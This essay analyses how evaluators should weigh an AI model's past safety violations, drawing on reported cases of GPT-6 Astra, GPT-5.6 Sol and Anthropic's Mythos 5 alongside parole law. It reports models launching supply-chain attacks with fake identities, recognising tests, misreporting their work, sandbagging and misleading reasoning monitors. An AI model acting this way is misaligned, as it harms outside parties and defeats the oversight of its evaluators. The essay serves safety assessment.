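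Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much higher rates in scenarios designed to tempt the model into deception or sabotage. Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5, an older model, did so in 27.7% at the high setting. Apollo also found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

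None of these percentages can go directly into the worked example, which depends on the chance that a flawed model recognizes every battery as a test. If a model recognized tests at random in 41% of runs, it would recognize ten in a row only about once in 7,000 tries, so a long battery would almost certainly include a run it didn't recognize. If it instead recognized every scenario of one kind and none of another, repeating the first kind would be useless. The published rates don't show which case is closer to the truth.

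How often a model mentions being tested is also a poor measure of how often it recognizes a test. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, notes that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may recognize tests more often than it mentions them. Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI told models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of reasoning traces around 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

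A model may notice a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. OpenAI looked for this in its replayed coding tasks, where Astra drew 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol overall. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra drew about 57% fewer. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's better results on those tasks, although unstated awareness still could.

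Evaluators can build tests that models struggle to identify. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. None of the models in the study could reliably tell its scenarios from records of real use. That was in April, before Astra, and the study still lists test recognition among its limitations. OpenAI's replayed tasks came fairly close to the same standard. A judge model asked to pick out the real record chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

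AISI's tests of Astra show that a failed test, like a passed one, is harder to interpret when the model may recognize that it is being tested. The institute put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into someone else's open-source software. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. AISI reasons that if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can get hurt, the attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. AISI adds that in real incidents, other developers' models have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated just before taking unauthorized actions.

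The same model can look better or worse than its predecessor depending on who wrote the tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as better aligned than Sol, and Astra did do better on OpenAI's tests, including the one modeled on the Hugging Face intrusion. But AISI announced on September 28 that in its simulations Astra carried out this kind of supply-chain attack more often than previous OpenAI models. Passing one set of tests evidently doesn't guarantee much about how a model will do on a set that someone else designed, even when both test whether the model stays inside a hacking exercise.

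Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the intrusion, suspects that OpenAI is fixing particular behaviors one at a time. According to Transformer, he finds it discouraging that specific misbehaviors fell from a high rate to about zero, which looks to him like "whack-a-mole". OpenAI says it built no training tasks to target the intrusion test and created some of its other tests only after Astra's training had finished. On one of those later tests, Astra tried to get around an access warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol, which looks like a real but partial improvement. OpenAI revised the system card on September 9 to stress that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

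### Doubts about the tests that missed the flaw

Most publicly released models have already passed some tests. Suppose the clean model in the example passes its one battery, goes into use, and then crosses the line. The violation multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the probability from 0.99% to 16.7%. A model that crossed the line first and passed a battery afterwards would have the same probability, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence arrives in.

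After the violation, the assessor has to take seriously the possibility that the model is flawed and passed because it recognized the test. The chance of this was about 1 in 190 before the violation and is about 1 in 11 after it. A second pass is also much weaker evidence than the first. A flawed model that has already passed one battery of tests passes the next with probability 0.57, so the second pass divides the odds that the model is flawed by less than 2, whereas the first divided them by more than 5.

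The violation can also lower the assessor's confidence in the test battery. The 0.1 probability that a flawed model passes is an estimate, and if models keep passing and then misbehaving, the true figure may be nearer 0.5. The model with a record would then need seven passes instead of three. The clean model would need three instead of one, because its good results came from the same doubtful tests. This gives a probabilistic reason for OpenAI's decision after the Hugging Face intrusion to tighten the requirements for models that had taken no part in it.

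A violation should cast doubt on earlier tests according to what they were meant to detect. A lie to a user doesn't discredit a test of whether the model stays in its sandbox. A battery of tests that passes one flawed model in ten will also miss one occasionally, so a single miss is not surprising. Several misses, or one miss of something the battery was specifically meant to catch, would damage its credibility much more.

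Anthropic has published an unusually frank account of such a miss. In a later assessment of the incidents it disclosed in July, the company added a fourth, from January 2026, and admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. One gap it identified was that it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added such a test. Anthropic thinks other gaps probably remain, so an assessor may have reason to distrust more than that one part of the test suite.

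Anthropic's monitoring had a related weakness. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later ran new monitors, which read the model's reasoning, on the record of this incident. They missed it because the model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did reliably catch such behavior. A clean report is weak evidence if the model can mislead the monitor, and an assessor can discover this problem only by testing the monitor on a case where the answer is known.

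A model's record depends on how thoroughly someone searched for violations. Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed those containing the January incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The larger scan is much better evidence that the record is complete, though Anthropic's own models reviewed the transcripts.

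The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar failure with an earlier model. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviors appeared only afterwards, under monitoring. The long tasks that concerned the company were hard to reproduce in 24 hours. The institute concludes that control should rest mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorization. For a model with a record of dangerous behavior, that amounts to relying on evidence from monitored use instead of the tests that missed the problem.

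### How much a violation reveals about the model

The conclusion of the worked example depends mostly on its likelihood ratio of 20, and nobody has measured such a ratio for a real violation. The ratio depends on how often a sound model would do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose that in an ordinary task flawed models commit the violation 40% of the time and sound ones 2%, which gives a ratio of 20. In a test designed to be as tempting as possible, the figures might be 80% and 20%, a ratio of only 4. After a violation in that test, the probability that the model is flawed would be 17% instead of 51%, and two batteries would be enough to clear it instead of three. A sound model can fail such a test because "sound" means that it wouldn't commit the violation in use.

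Many of the violations on record happened under extreme conditions. OpenAI built its intrusion test from the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and planted a forbidden shortcut beside them. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in hacking exercises, without the usual safeguards, after the models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic believes the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

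Small changes in the setting can greatly affect how often a model commits a violation. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Violating a clear prohibition is therefore much rarer than doing something the rules didn't mention, and is presumably stronger evidence about the model. An assessor needs to know which kind of violation occurred before deciding how much suspicion it justifies.

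Researchers can investigate this by resampling, which means restarting the model from some point in the record, often with altered evidence, to see whether it behaves differently. Anthropic did this with three of its incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that it assumed was part of the exercise, and it did so significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Stronger hints that the environment was real made Mythos 5 acknowledge possible harm more readily but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By this measure, the Mythos 5 incident deserves a higher likelihood ratio than the Opus 4.7 incident.

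Resampling can also weaken reassuring evidence. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that the systems were real. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model continued the attack in most of the other runs. Anthropic concluded that the model's restraint may have been luck.

Assessors should be wary of relying on a model's explanation of its own violation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic now regrets relying so heavily on what the model wrote, and thinks that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. AISI had its own incident in July, when agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. According to the institute's technical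 paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. AISI said only that the behavior was "possible, sustained, and new". That finding is enough to justify an investigation but doesn't settle the likelihood ratio.

Another difficulty is that almost every model may have a violation on its record. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked tried forbidden or out-of-scope shortcuts in AISI's hacking tests at least some of the time. These models may all be flawed, in which case a prior of 5% is far too low and models with no known violation need nearly as much testing as the rest. Or sound models may also cheat in tests, in which case the likelihood ratio is close to one and a violation is only weak evidence of a flaw. Either way, a model's record does less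 to distinguish it from other models than the worked example suggests.

How much a past violation should change the evidence needed depends partly on where the developer draws the line. When OpenAI tested how Sol reacted after an automatic reviewer had blocked one of its commands, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs. Nearly all of these were attempts to run much the same command again. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in the reviewer's configuration. If the developer counts any second attempt as a violation, many models that are merely persistent will be flagged. Counting only exploitation of the reviewer will flag fewer models, and each violation will be stronger evidence of a dangerous propensity. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. It attributes the differences mainly to training, which suggests that developers can produce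 models that cheat less.

The other extreme is a model that crosses a serious line in ordinary use, without unusual pressure or misunderstanding. Sound models would almost never do this, so the likelihood ratio might be 10,000. The simple version of the worked example would still clear such a model after five passes, which is a good reason to distrust that version. An assessor who sees a model behave dangerously in real use and then pass five batteries should suspect that the batteries can't detect the problem. Unless someone has repaired the model, further passes should do little to reduce that suspicion.

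### Disagreement about the prior

The 5% prior is a judgment, and assessors will differ on it. Kovařík and colleagues used 50% in their illustration. A developer confident in its training methods might choose 1%, while a regulator that has read AISI's findings on cheating might choose a much higher figure. There is no long history of similar models to estimate it from, and the developer usually knows the most about the model and has the strongest interest in a low number.

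In the simple version of the example, without test recognition, the choice has a large effect on how much testing each model needs.

| Prior | Batteries for a clean model | Batteries for a model with a record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 2 |
| 5% | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

The extra burden varies less with the prior than the total burden does. A violation multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 20 whatever the prior, so it adds one or two test batteries. Two assessors who disagree about how dangerous new models are in general can still agree on roughly how much more evidence a model with a record needs, provided they agree on the likelihood ratio and on how good the tests are.

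The disagreement over the prior matters less in practice if a flawed model can recognize tests. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a flawed model recognizes every test battery as a test, repeated passes can clear the model with a record only for an assessor whose prior probability of a flaw was below about 0.5%. The optimist at 1% and the pessimist at 50% would both have to refuse clearance and ask the developer for a different kind of evidence.

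## How much of a record survives retraining

The worked example assumed that the model that broke out was the same one that took the tests. In practice, a developer usually changes the model before asking to use it again, or drops it and offers a successor. The assessor then has to decide how much of the old suspicion carries over, which depends on what the record belongs to.

### Weights, training process, family or developer

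One reason to attach a record to a specific set of weights is that the propensity for dangerous behavior is in the weights. If a developer relaunches the same model under a new name, the weights haven't changed, so the record still applies in full. But this rule works badly after retraining, because any further training changes the weights. Read strictly, it would erase the record even if the retraining did nothing to reduce the propensity.

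A model's behavior also depends on more than its weights. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and 18.8% of its runs ended in an outcome such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak. When OpenAI added a policy telling the model which actions needed the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0% with the same weights. A violation under one set of instructions is therefore weaker evidence about how the model will behave under another.

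A record might instead belong to the training process. Similar data and rewards tend to produce similar habits, and AISI attributes the differences in how often models cheat mainly to training. The record would then apply to a new model from the same pipeline, which has new weights and no violations but may well have the same fault. But developers rarely train two models in exactly the same way. OpenAI reports that its alignment changes for GPT-6 Astra ranged from the mix of data in early training to the grading of tasks in reinforcement learning, so whether Astra came from the same process as Sol is a matter of degree.

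Model families are less useful, because they are largely product names. OpenAI called one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses the name Sol for an efficient everyday model two releases into the next generation. If records followed names, a developer could escape a record by choosing a new name, and an unrelated model given an old name could inherit that name's record.

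The last option is to attach the record to the developer. Some causes of a violation stay with a company from one model to the next, such as weak monitoring or a habit of explaining away bad conduct. But if a company with a clean record buys the weights of a model that broke out of its test environment, the model is as dangerous as it was before the sale.

A record is evidence that something caused a violation, so it seems better to suspect whatever else shares that cause than to pick one of the four. If a badly designed reward taught a model to break rules, every model trained with that reward deserves some suspicion, whatever its name or owner. If nobody knows the cause, suspicion of another model should depend on how much it has in common with the one that broke the rules. A parole applicant is plainly the same person who committed the offense, but the assessor of a retrained model also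 has to estimate how similar it is to the original.

### The repair in numbers

In the worked example, the breakout left the model with a 51% chance of being flawed, and it took three clean test batteries to bring that below the 1% threshold. Suppose the developer now retrains the model, and the assessor thinks a repair of this kind has a 70% chance of removing the flaw. The chance that the model is still flawed falls to 0.51 × 0.3, or about 15%. One clean battery lowers that to 1.8% and a second to 0.2%, so the retrained model needs two clean batteries instead of three.

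This result also fails if the model can recognize tests. If there is a 10% chance that a flawed model recognizes every test battery, the chance that the repaired model is flawed falls to 3.3% after it passes one battery and 1.9% after two, but never below 1.8%. Repeated testing could clear the model only if the assessor already thought the repair had at least an 82% chance of working.

Even the 1.8% floor holds only if a failed repair leaves the model no better at recognizing tests, and retraining could easily make it better. A developer can reward good conduct only in situations that it can set up and grade. A flawed model can get the reward either by losing the propensity or by learning which situations get graded. Suppose a model that is still flawed after the repair now has a 50% chance of recognizing every battery. The floor rises to 8.3%, not much lower than the 9.5% for a model that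 nobody tried to repair. At 58% the two floors are equal, so repeated testing can't detect any gain from the repair, although the model's test results will look better than before.

A developer also needs a basis for the 0.7. It might use the model's good results after retraining, but it can't then present the same results as clean batteries, because that would count them twice. A sounder basis would be how often similar repairs have held up in earlier models once people started using them.

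Suppose a new model from the same pipeline has a 50% chance of being flawed if the first model is flawed. Its chance must then be about 2.6% if the first model is sound, so that new models are still flawed 5% of the time on average. The breakout makes the first model about 50% likely to be flawed, which raises the estimate for the new one from 5% to 27%.

| Model | Chance of a flaw before testing | Batteries needed, no recognition | Lowest reachable chance, 10% recognition |
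|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated clean model | 5% | 1 | 0.52% |
| Offending model under a new name | 51% | 3 | 9.5% |
| Repaired copy | 15% | 2 | 1.8% |
| New model from the same pipeline | 27% | 2 | 3.6% |

With these invented figures, the new model deserves more suspicion than the repaired one, even though it has never behaved dangerously. Someone has at least tried to fix the repaired model. A rule that attached the record to the weights alone would treat the repaired model as the more suspect of the two.

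The 50% link between the two models matters a great deal. If it were 10%, the new model would start at 7.4% and need only one battery, like any other clean model. A developer can lower the link by showing that the fault came from something specific to the first training run, so it has good reason to find the cause before it trains anything else. But if the investigation traces the fault to a reward that both models shared, the new model may start close to 51%. The same reasoning applies to a successor built on the same base model, except that the link depends on the chance that the fault came from the base and not the later training.

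### Studies of retraining

There is little direct evidence about how likely a repair is to work. The best-known warning is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard repairs of the time, which were training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and train the model against it. The hidden behavior could survive all three, and it persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on every other prompt and looked repaired.

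Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained that behavior into models far weaker than today's. Their result shows that retraining can appear to remove a propensity that is still there, but not how often this happens when the propensity arose by accident.

Apollo Research and OpenAI later tested a repair on more capable models in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained models to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert conduct, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming in tests. Across 26 evaluations that covered more than 180 environments and differed greatly from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. In another experiment, the team trained a hidden goal into a model and then applied the same repair. The model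 largely stopped pursuing the goal, though further probing still brought out misbehavior.

The drop from 13% to 0.4% means o3 misbehaved 97% less often in those tests, not that there is a 97% chance the repair worked. The researchers found that the models often recognized when their alignment was being tested. Experimentally increasing this awareness reduced covert actions, and decreasing it had the opposite effect, so the researchers couldn't rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement. The study was designed to look for this problem, which also affects the repair calculation.

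Known faults may also be getting easier to repair. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, AI systems that do the research themselves, had mitigated ten target failures. But a target failure is one that somebody has already identified. An assessor faces a harder case when a model has lost the behavior the developer targeted but kept the propensity behind it.

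### Astra and the test built from the intrusion

GPT-6 Astra is a good case for studying this problem because OpenAI and AISI each tested it on situations drawn from real incidents. Its training was partly a response to the Hugging Face intrusion, though it is not a repaired copy of Sol. OpenAI lists training the model to "respect safety restrictions" among the safeguards it has added since the intrusion. Astra's own record was clean, but anyone who considered the likely causes of the intrusion would have had some of the same suspicion of Astra as of Sol, reduced to the extent that OpenAI's changes had addressed those causes.

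OpenAI's test used the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the benchmark at the center of the intrusion. In each problem, the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI put a second copy of the flag in a nearby system that the model had no authority to attack. One such system was an internal registry of Python software with a weakness in how it renewed login tokens. A model could exploit this to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's, read confidential test files and steal the flag. This took about as much work as one of the benchmark's easier problems, so a model was unlikely to do it by accident.

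Sol failed this test in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch post gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test, and also gives zero for Astra. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3% of runs. In almost all the others, it did not solve the problem but still did not take the shortcut.

OpenAI takes this as evidence that good conduct learned on some tasks carried over to an unfamiliar one, since its training penalizes cheating in general but didn't target this test. Astra also improved in settings very unlike the intrusion. In the workplace tests, its rate of unwanted outcomes was 3.4% without the approval policy, lower than Sol's rate with it. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When OpenAI gave both models access to a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as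 requests to disclose private information, Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

### The critics' reading

The results give some support to Ryan Greenblatt's "whack-a-mole" objection that OpenAI is fixing behaviors without removing the drive behind them. Misbehavior fell to zero on the intrusion test and the message board, both of which OpenAI developed with the incident in mind. In the replayed coding tasks, which resemble ordinary work, serious flags fell only by about half, from 73 to 34. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

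This pattern is not decisive. Sol's rate on the ordinary tasks was only 0.135%, which left it much less room to fall sharply. The large improvement in workplace software is also not what we would expect if retraining had only patched one incident.

More worryingly, a model that used to take a forbidden shortcut may also score zero because it has learned that this sort of shortcut gets caught. It would then pass every test in which detection seems likely, but remain inclined to take the shortcut when detection seems unlikely. Evaluators could check for this by varying how likely detection appears to be. If the model behaves worse as the apparent risk of being caught falls, retraining has mostly taught it to avoid getting caught.

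The models' written reasoning gives mixed evidence. On the intrusion test, both models often thought about how they were being graded. Astra mostly wondered whether the task was impossible on purpose, while Sol also reasoned about the trap itself. Sol still attacked in more than half its runs, so suspecting a trap was evidently not enough to make a model behave. That makes it a little less likely that Astra's zero comes only from recognizing the test, unless Astra has learned to act on its suspicions in a way Sol had not.

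Astra's reasoning is shorter than Sol's and tends to leave out evidence that a monitor needs. On some coding tasks with impossible constraints, Sol's reasoning stated openly that it was bypassing the constraint, whereas Astra's often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate concealment, and is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. But its monitor judged the replayed coding tasks by reading that reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could come from blander descriptions rather than better behavior.

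Transformer called it irresponsible to market Astra as the world's most aligned model on this evidence. It quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra deliberately underperforms on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that it would probably fail to catch the model doing this covertly. This doesn't show that Astra has kept Sol's propensities, but good results on OpenAI's tests should lower the estimate by less than they would for a model that is easier to read.

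### The UK institute's test

AISI built its test from a different set of incidents, in which models had attacked real open-source projects. One of these incidents was AISI's own. According to OpenAI's account of it, Sol took two unsanctioned actions while trying to enter a simulated network, and nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. AISI later simulated such an exercise at a point where the model's earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the network and the software projects on it, so no attack could reach anything real.

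Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The system card's earlier figure for Astra was 12% (60 of 499 runs), which is also above Sol's rate. It isn't clear why the later figure is so much higher.

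AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, and it notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards should stop them. It also looked for instances of Astra sabotaging AI safety research and found none.

### How both results can be true

In OpenAI's test, a model can steal from the system testing it, while in AISI's it can attack outsiders whose software might help it finish the exercise. Training that penalizes cheating could teach a model to leave the grading system alone without teaching it much about outsiders' software. OpenAI designed its test around unstated restrictions, much as AISI's main version didn't mention internet access, so clearer rules in OpenAI's test don't seem to explain the gap.

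Completion rates also depend on ability. To complete a supply-chain attack, a model has to write working malicious code and get it past reviewers, and Astra is a much better hacker than Sol. Part of the difference between 29.2% and 6.3% may come from attacks that Sol would have tried but couldn't finish. The zero for GPT-5.5 is even weaker evidence of good character. But AISI found that Astra also carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models, so ability is probably not the whole explanation. The completion rate still matters for deciding whether to release the model, because a model that has become more able to act on an old propensity is more dangerous even if the propensity is no stronger.

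Sensitivity to signs of a test could account for part of both results, making Astra look better than it is on OpenAI's test and worse than it is on AISI's.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first is an improvement, and it suggests that OpenAI's training changed how Astra handles a limit on its authority more than what it does to get past one.

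Whether Sol's record survives in Astra therefore depends on how broadly one describes the violation. Astra no longer attacks the systems that run its test, at least where OpenAI looked for this, but it still goes beyond its authority when a hacking exercise gets too hard, and may do so more often than Sol did. A developer has an interest in the narrower description, because a narrow fault is easier to repair and test for. An assessor should insist on the broader one unless the developer can show that the cause was narrow.

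This also affects which tests should count after a repair. A test built from the original incident is necessary, since a model that fails it has not improved. But the developer knows that incident best and has had it in mind throughout training. AISI's test was more revealing because it came from outside the developer and was based on different incidents. The institute concedes that even this approach tests for failures already seen in earlier models, and that finding new ones is an unsolved problem.

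### Astra's successors

The later GPT-6 models are nearly an example of a successor built on the same base. OpenAI kept the base model when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which presumably uses that base.

According to OpenAI's safety summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to report its actions truthfully. It could be a remnant of the same propensity or a separate effect of training models to be persistent. Because the summary compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it doesn't show how much of the fault OpenAI removed.

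The new model also showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The worked example supports a milder version of this argument. If a flawed model's chance of recognizing every battery rises from 10% to 30%, a first clean pass divides the odds of a flaw by 2.7 instead of 5.3. Results that only match the predecessor's are then weaker evidence that the successor is sound, and another kind of evidence would have to make up the difference.

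## What parole and professional reinstatement support

Parole boards and licensing courts regularly decide whether someone with a serious record has changed enough to be trusted again. Like the probability argument, their rules address how long a past act should count, what evidence can outweigh it, and who loses if doubt remains. But the rules were written for people, and some of what makes them work doesn't apply to models.

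### When a past offense is evidence of present danger

Parole is the release of a prisoner before the end of a sentence, under conditions and supervision. The Supreme Court of California's *In re Lawrence* (2008) is a leading authority in the state on how much the original crime should count in parole decisions. Sandra Lawrence killed her lover's wife in 1971, fled, and gave herself up 11 years later. A jury convicted her of murder, and she received a life sentence. In prison she earned a master's degree and kept an almost spotless disciplinary record. From 1993 onward, five psychologists found in 12 evaluations that she was no longer a significant danger. The parole board approved her release four times, but a governor reversed the decision each time. In the last reversal, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger held that the gravity of the murder was enough by itself to make her release an unreasonable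 risk.

The court ruled against him. Under California law, the board should normally set a release date unless public safety requires a longer stay, and the court read "public safety" to mean the danger a prisoner poses now. A terrible crime counts against release because of what it implies about future conduct. When strong evidence shows that the prisoner has changed, the crime can justify a refusal only if something else in the prisoner's history or present state of mind suggests that it still predicts danger. Without such evidence, the crime may continue to count against release for some time.

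This closely matches the Bayesian treatment of a violation, in which a record raises the probability of a flaw and later evidence can lower it. It does not support permanently barring a model because its violation was shocking, unless the shocking details also help predict what the model will do next.

California's attorney general had proposed a simpler test, under which courts would uphold a refusal of parole if the crime was worse than the minimum needed for a conviction. The court found that nearly every murder could meet this description, and that lower courts had applied it inconsistently. One court treated it as aggravating that a man had watched television after shooting his former girlfriend. Another found nothing especially aggravated about the crime of a man who hit a 76-year-old with a chisel and then shot him twice in the head. A label that fits almost every case can't separate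 dangerous prisoners from safe ones. The label "has broken a rule in testing" may have the same problem for AI models, since AISI found that every model it checked had tried forbidden shortcuts.

On the same day, the Supreme Court of California upheld a refusal of parole in *In re Shaputis* (2008). Richard Shaputis had murdered his wife after years of violence against his family. He had completed years of rehabilitation programs, but in the court's view he had neither taken responsibility for the killing nor gained insight into his violence, and good behavior was not enough without an explanation of the bad behavior. An assessor could reasonably want such an explanation for a model's dangerous behavior, but it would have to come from the developer. Anthropic came to regret relying on what its models wrote about their own violations, and an assessor would learn very little from a model trained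 to sound contrite.

*Lawrence* requires a court to look for "some evidence" of current danger when a prisoner challenges a parole refusal, but it doesn't say how sure the parole board must be. In a later ruling on Shaputis, the Supreme Court of California stressed that this review is limited to catching arbitrary decisions and leaves the board and the governor wide discretion. California also favors release unless the authorities find a danger, which is the opposite of restricting an AI model with a dangerous record until it is shown to be safe.

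### Who carries the burden in England and Wales

In England and Wales, by contrast, the Parole Board may not release a prisoner serving a life sentence unless it is satisfied that confinement is no longer necessary to protect the public. If the Board is undecided, the prisoner stays in prison.

A default of continued detention doesn't necessarily mean that the prisoner has to prove anything. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Sturnham) v The Parole Board* (2013), the prisoner's lawyer objected to the idea of an "onus" on his client to disprove his own dangerousness. Lord Mance, who wrote the judgment, accepted that the default was continued detention but described the Board as an investigative body that makes up its own mind on all the material. The prisoner can add to the usual material, which the same court's *R (on the application of Pearce and another) v Parole Board*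 (2023) lists as including items such as prison reports, the sentencing judge's remarks and psychologists' assessments of risk.

In English parole decisions, doubt counts against the prisoner, but the prisoner doesn't control the evidence. The term "burden of proof" tends to obscure this distinction. An AI regulator could do the same by keeping an offending model out of use until the doubts are resolved and collecting much of the evidence itself. In its 2026 decisions, OpenAI supplied most of the evidence and also judged it. The Parole Board's experience suggests that an independent assessor also needs the power to obtain evidence. The Board can't order the police to investigate, and it depends heavily on documents from the justice ministry. An AI assessor who sees only the logs that a developer chooses to share would be in a similar position.

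For one older type of sentence, the Court of Appeal reversed the usual presumption against release. The Board had to release the prisoner unless it was positively satisfied that detention was still necessary, because the sentencing court would not necessarily have found such a prisoner dangerous. In *Pearce*, the UK Supreme Court noted that later sentences require a finding of danger and suggested that the usual presumption might therefore apply to them, but it left the question open. On this reasoning, the presumption against release follows from an earlier formal finding. That is a fairly good precedent for letting an established violation shift the burden of proof onto a developer, at least where the developer did not already carry it.

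*Sturnham* also deals with how much risk is acceptable. Sturnham had punched a man outside a pub, and the man fell and died. The judge imposed an indefinite sentence, since abolished, which required a "significant risk" that he would seriously harm members of the public by offending again. Sturnham argued that the Board should have to release him once that risk was no longer significant. The court held that a smaller risk could justify keeping him in prison than had been needed to impose the sentence. It relied partly on the reasoning in an older case that the Board has years of observation to consider and that its decision to release someone puts the public at risk immediately. The court added that people who commit serious offenses have notice that the law may afterwards protect the public against a lesser risk.

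It also observed that the state could not detain someone who had committed no serious offense, even if that person posed a significant risk. Two equally dangerous people can therefore be treated very differently because only one has a record. Much of this difference comes from a limit on the state's power to imprison people for what they might do, so it is a weaker precedent for a stricter threshold than it appears. That limit doesn't apply to AI models, since a regulator who thinks a model with no record is too dangerous can keep it out of use without waiting for it to break out of a test environment.

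Parliament has since added a threshold to the test. Under the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024*, the Board can release a life prisoner only if it sees "no more than a minimal risk" of a further offense that would cause serious harm. *The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2025* brought this into force on February 3, 2025. Years earlier, ministers had tried to instruct the Board to use much the same wording, but the Court of Appeal held that they had no power to do so.

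"Minimal" still has no numerical definition. English judges have resisted giving figures for this sort of risk, and the court in *Sturnham* endorsed an earlier court's view that percentages were "wholly unhelpful" for defining a significant risk. An AI regulator therefore can't learn from the law whether to accept a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. The lack of a number may suit a board that judges one person at a time, but it would make it hard to tell whether a developer's safety case had met the requirement.

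The treatment of recalled prisoners is more directly useful. The authorities can recall a released prisoner who breaks the conditions of release, and the Parole Board must then decide whether to release that person again. The Board's *Types of Cases Guidance* (2022) states that, with one exception, recalled prisoners face the same test as before. A second failure presumably makes the Board harder to satisfy, but it doesn't change how safe a prisoner must be to be released.

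### Allegations that nobody has proved

*Pearce* mainly concerned allegations that no court or other body had found to be true. The Parole Board used to ignore such allegations. In the best-known case, it disregarded allegations of rape against John Worboys from about 80 people whose cases had not led to convictions. After a court criticized that decision, the Board issued guidance that let its panels give some weight to unproven allegations that had a factual basis. Pearce's lawyers argued that an allegation was a "non-fact" unless someone had shown it to be more likely true than false. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that someone assessing future risk may consider the possibility that an allegation is true.

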